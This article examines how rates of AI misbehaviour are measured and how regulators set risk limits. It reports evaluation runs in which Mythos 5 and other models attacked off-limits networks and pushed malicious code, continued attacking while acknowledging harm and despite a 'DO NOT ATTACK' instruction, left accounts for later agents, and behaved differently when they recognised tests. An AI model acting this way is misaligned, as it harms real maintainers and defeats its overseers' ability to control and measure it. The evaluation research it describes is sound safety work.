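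Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a rate of 9 in 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval would be 10% to 36%, but it assumes independent runs. These runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. The rate also depends on faults in the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in ten Mythos 5 runs, the instructions declared the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and the model tried to attack that network anyway in seven of them.

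Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the attack for AISI. They returned the model to the moment before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary it had kept of its own work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator returned the output of the model's commands, so nothing reached the internet. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but even with 16 edits it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (95% interval 3% to 31%).

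Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. A developer who had only asked a model about such attacks would therefore have learned little about how often it carries them out.

The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios, to find out whether the behaviour was peculiar to the original task.

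| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code in the new scenarios | Frequently attacked in the replay while acknowledging harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Excluded |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Yes |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Yes |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Yes |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | No |

GPT-5.5's results show most clearly that rates measured in advance can mislead. The model never tried to deliver malicious code in the new scenarios but frequently did so in the replay, which started with an attack already under way. Its main stated reason for stopping short of an attack in the new scenarios was practical obstacles rather than restraint, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier.

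If a model makes no attacks in 100 independently drawn scenarios, the 3/n rule gives a 95% upper bound of 3% on its average attack rate over scenarios of the same kind. Running the same scenarios again hardly lowers this bound. The bound also assumes that the model would behave the same way outside a test. If the model recognises 90 of the 100 scenarios as alignment tests and always behaves well in those, only the other ten provide evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the upper bound rises to 26%.

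This is why the two October reports differ on the newer Claude models, which attacked far less. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognised the evaluation. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in only 2% of runs, but Järviniemi and colleagues found much more evaluation awareness in its successors.

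Recognising a simulation can also raise a measured rate. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might attack less often when it believes the targets are real. AISI had tested Astra for this behaviour before its release, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a higher rate than for earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such results as important evidence even if the model suspects a simulation, because Mythos 5 also described its target as simulated when it was real.

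### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

For each risk, signatories must define measurable tiers, normally based on capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must explain why a given tier is acceptable, and may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after allowing for a safety margin. The margin has to take account of

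- capability gains after the assessment,
- weak elicitation and the past accuracy of similar assessments,
- the chance that someone gets around the safeguards.

These are the right sources of error to cover, and records like the July incident should widen the margin. But the code lets developers choose the size of the margin. It also accepts risk estimates in numbers, words or both, so a signatory can comply without stating any upper bound on the probability of harm.

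California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophe partly by its scale, which must be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage from one incident. It does not set a maximum probability for such a catastrophe.

Federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies must choose their auditors before they know the standards. The reported terms include no numerical limit on harm. Auditors with access to complete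 test records could still improve the statistical evidence by checking how many runs a developer made before publishing its best one.

### Should the limit be a number?

Supporters of numerical limits point to industries that already use them. In aviation, "extremely improbable" means a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. If AI developers use such words without numbers, readers can't tell which of these standards is closer to what the developers mean.

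Regulators can also add up risks when they are stated as numbers. A common benchmark for nuclear reactors is at most one damaged core per 10,000 years of reactor operation. With 400 reactors, that allows one such accident every 25 years on average, and the public can debate whether this is acceptable. Regulators can't calculate a total for several AI companies that each describe their risk only as "low".

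Critics reply that a numerical estimate can make a risk seem better understood than it is. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with the lowest figures coming from management. The 24 successful flights before it showed, with 95% confidence, only that the chance was below 12% per flight. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1.5%, which is about 1,500 times management's estimate.

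The nuclear industry's experience gives some support to each side. In 1975, the *Reactor Safety Study* calculated the probability of serious accidents at American plants. A review three years later concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty, and in January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The study's overall probabilities were unreliable, but it had correctly identified small leaks of coolant and operators' mistakes as major sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident.

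*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes that companies state the level of risk they consider acceptable, use it to help set capability thresholds, and make most decisions by those thresholds, because risk estimates are still too unreliable to base release decisions on directly. Stating the acceptable risk would at least make clear how much harm a capability threshold is meant to prevent. A company would still need an upper bound on its model's capability to show that the model is below the threshold.

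Numerical limits also suit some hazards better than others. A regulator could already require a developer to show, with 95% confidence, that a specified judge flags at most one in a million replies to a service's ordinary traffic. The developer can meet that requirement by sampling 3 million replies, if the judge flags none of them. If the limit applied instead to the chance that a hostile state could use stolen weights to build a weapon, no sample would represent the attacks, and the developer would have to estimate that chance by judgement.
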